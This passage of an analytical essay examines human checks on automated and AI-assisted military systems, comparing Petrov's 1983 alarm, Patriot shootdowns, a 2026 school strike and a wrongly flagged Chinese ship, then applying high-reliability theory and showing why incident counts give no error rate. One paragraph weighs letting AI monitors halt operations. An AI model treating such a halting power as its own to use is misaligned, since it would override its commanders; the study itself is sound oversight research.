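All these outlets repeat CNN's story, so their number adds nothing to the evidence. CNN's four sources are unnamed, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered its questions. Four people familiar with the episode are still better evidence than one. The central claim, that an AI-assisted report was wrong, is better supported than the claim that it almost caused a war, because China might have responded to a boarding only with a protest.

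### Information, time and authority

A person responsible for stopping a machine's errors needs some information from another source, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse. The table compares the incidents on these points and lists the two Patriot shootdowns separately.

| Incident | Independent information | Time | Authority to refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Some: expectations about a real attack, and weak evidence from radar | About 5 minutes | Could report a false alarm; others decided on any launch | Check held |
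| Tornado, 2003 | Very little: no reply from the aircraft and poor communications | About 1 minute | Yes | Two killed |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Apparently too little to correct the false track | Very short | Yes in principle, but automatic mode fired without approval | One killed |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Plenty, but the analyst's note was in another system | Days of planning, though only minutes for much of the list | Yes | More than 150 killed |
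| Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes: the manifest and the intercepts | Unknown, but enough | Yes | Check held just before the boarding |

Authority was the most common of the three. In nearly every row somebody was entitled to say no, and policies that require human approval guarantee little more than that authority. Both checks that worked depended on a person who looked beyond the machine's conclusion. Petrov compared the warning with what he knew about war, and the officials who stopped the boarding went back to the original intelligence. The information at Minab was better than anything Petrov had, but it apparently never reached the people who approved the target.

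The risk of waiting also differed considerably. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, so hesitation seemed likely to kill them. The Chinese ship would still have been at sea a few hours later, and the building in Minab was a fixed target. Planners wanted to strike many targets at once, before Iran could respond, but removing one doubtful building from a list of 1,000 would hardly have reduced the surprise. A rule that treats all targets as equally urgent deprives checkers of time they could have had with little risk to the operation.

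The incidents also differed in what happened when people did nothing. In 1983 and on the approach to the Chinese ship, nothing happened if people refused to act, whereas Patriot in automatic mode fired unless someone stopped it. A supervisor's brief distraction does no harm if the system must wait for approval, but it may kill a pilot if the system fires by default. This is a strong reason to use automatic fire only where there is no time for approval.

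### High-reliability organisations

All these failures took place inside organisations, and the quality of the organisation may matter as much as the quality of the software. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, develops this idea from high reliability theory, the main reply to Perrow's normal accident theory. Its researchers studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid, and identified five attributes of organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents:

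- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff report and study every mistake and near miss. They treat a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** People with different expertise interpret the same event, and reviewers regularly try to prove the accepted view wrong.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always knows the current state of the system and keeps asking whether the known inputs explain its behaviour.
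- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practise responding to surprises and improvising.
- **Under-specified structures.** Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. News of an anomaly spreads widely, in the hope that it will reach someone who understands it.

Dietterich concludes from this that nobody should deploy AI in a high-risk setting where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events to find 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also produced 2,451 false alarms, more than ten for each correct match. A police force can probably manage this if staff examine every alarm, look for patterns in the errors and keep the list of warrants up to date. An officer with a body camera who is confronting someone believed to be armed cannot do any of that, so the same software would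 be unacceptable there.

The attributes fit the incidents closely. At Minab an analyst noticed the anomaly, but the information went into one unconnected system and no further. Exercises had revealed Patriot's identification problem long before the war. Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him for leaving the log incomplete during the alarm, and such a reprimand does little to encourage people to report near misses. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams removed people whose expertise differed from that of the targeting staff, and a demand for more than 1,000 strikes in a day made it hard for anyone to halt the process. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship acted in line with the theory, although only at the last moment.

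This close fit calls for some caution, because after a disaster it is easy to find good habits that an organisation lacked. The original research concentrated on organisations that already had good records, so it may have missed others that had the same habits but suffered accidents anyway. Dietterich cites Scharre's report that the US Navy adopted these practices on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shootdown of 1988. This shows that an armed force can try them, but not how many errors they prevented.

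His condition is also hard to apply in advance. If a targeting staff has carried out 100 strikes with no known error, the rule of three shows only that its error rate is probably below 3 per cent, and that assumes someone investigated every strike. An organisation can also lose its reliability between certification and use, as Central Command's civilian-harm team did when it shrank from ten people to one. Refusing to deploy a system has risks too. Patriot crews were poorly prepared to question their computers, but the system also defended troops against nine ballistic missiles. A more practical rule would have limited how weak organisations could use the system, for example by letting Patriot engage ballistic missiles but requiring outside confirmation before it fired at anything that could be an aircraft. Even this rule could fail, as the F/A-18 case shows, because the system had classified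 that aircraft as a ballistic missile.

Dietterich also proposes that AI systems should monitor the people around them for overconfidence, complacency and reduced attention, and should have the power to halt operations if they detect any of these. A monitor that detected officers approving targets in 20 seconds each could be useful. Giving it the power to stop operations is much riskier, for the same reasons as any other fail-stop design in defence. Alerting a senior officer who is under less time pressure instead would keep most of the benefit.

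### Why incidents give no failure rate

Two of the five rows in the table ended with a successful check, but this sample can't show how often people miss errors, because whether an error becomes public has little to do with how common it is. A strike that kills more than 100 children attracts journalists, satellite analysts and United Nations investigators, while there is no record of a wrong chatbot answer that an analyst notices and deletes.

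The size of this distortion can be large. Let u be the chance that an uncaught error becomes public and c the chance that a caught one does. The share of publicly known errors that were uncaught is then

m × u / (m × u + (1 − m) × c).

Suppose people catch 90 per cent of errors, so m, the share they miss, is 0.1. Suppose also that half of the uncaught errors become public, but only 1 in 100 of the caught ones. Out of 1,000 errors, the public would hear of 50 uncaught and 9 caught, and would estimate m at 0.85. Secrecy can also make the estimate too low, because an uncaught error that nobody investigates is counted as a success.

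The incidents also do not provide the number of correct decisions, which is needed to calculate an error rate. Petrov's refusal is a single trial. If he faced one false alarm and caught it, the 95 per cent upper bound on the fraction of false alarms he would miss is 0.95, which gives almost no information about his reliability. One of CNN's sources said that other AI errors had occurred in the intelligence community, but gave no count of those errors or of the correct reports.

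Armed forces could calculate some of these figures from records they already hold. For example, Palantir's new functions in Maven check approved targets for faults that human reviewers missed. If the Pentagon verified these faults and divided their number by the number of targets re-examined, it would have a minimum rate at which its staff approve bad records. It has published neither number.
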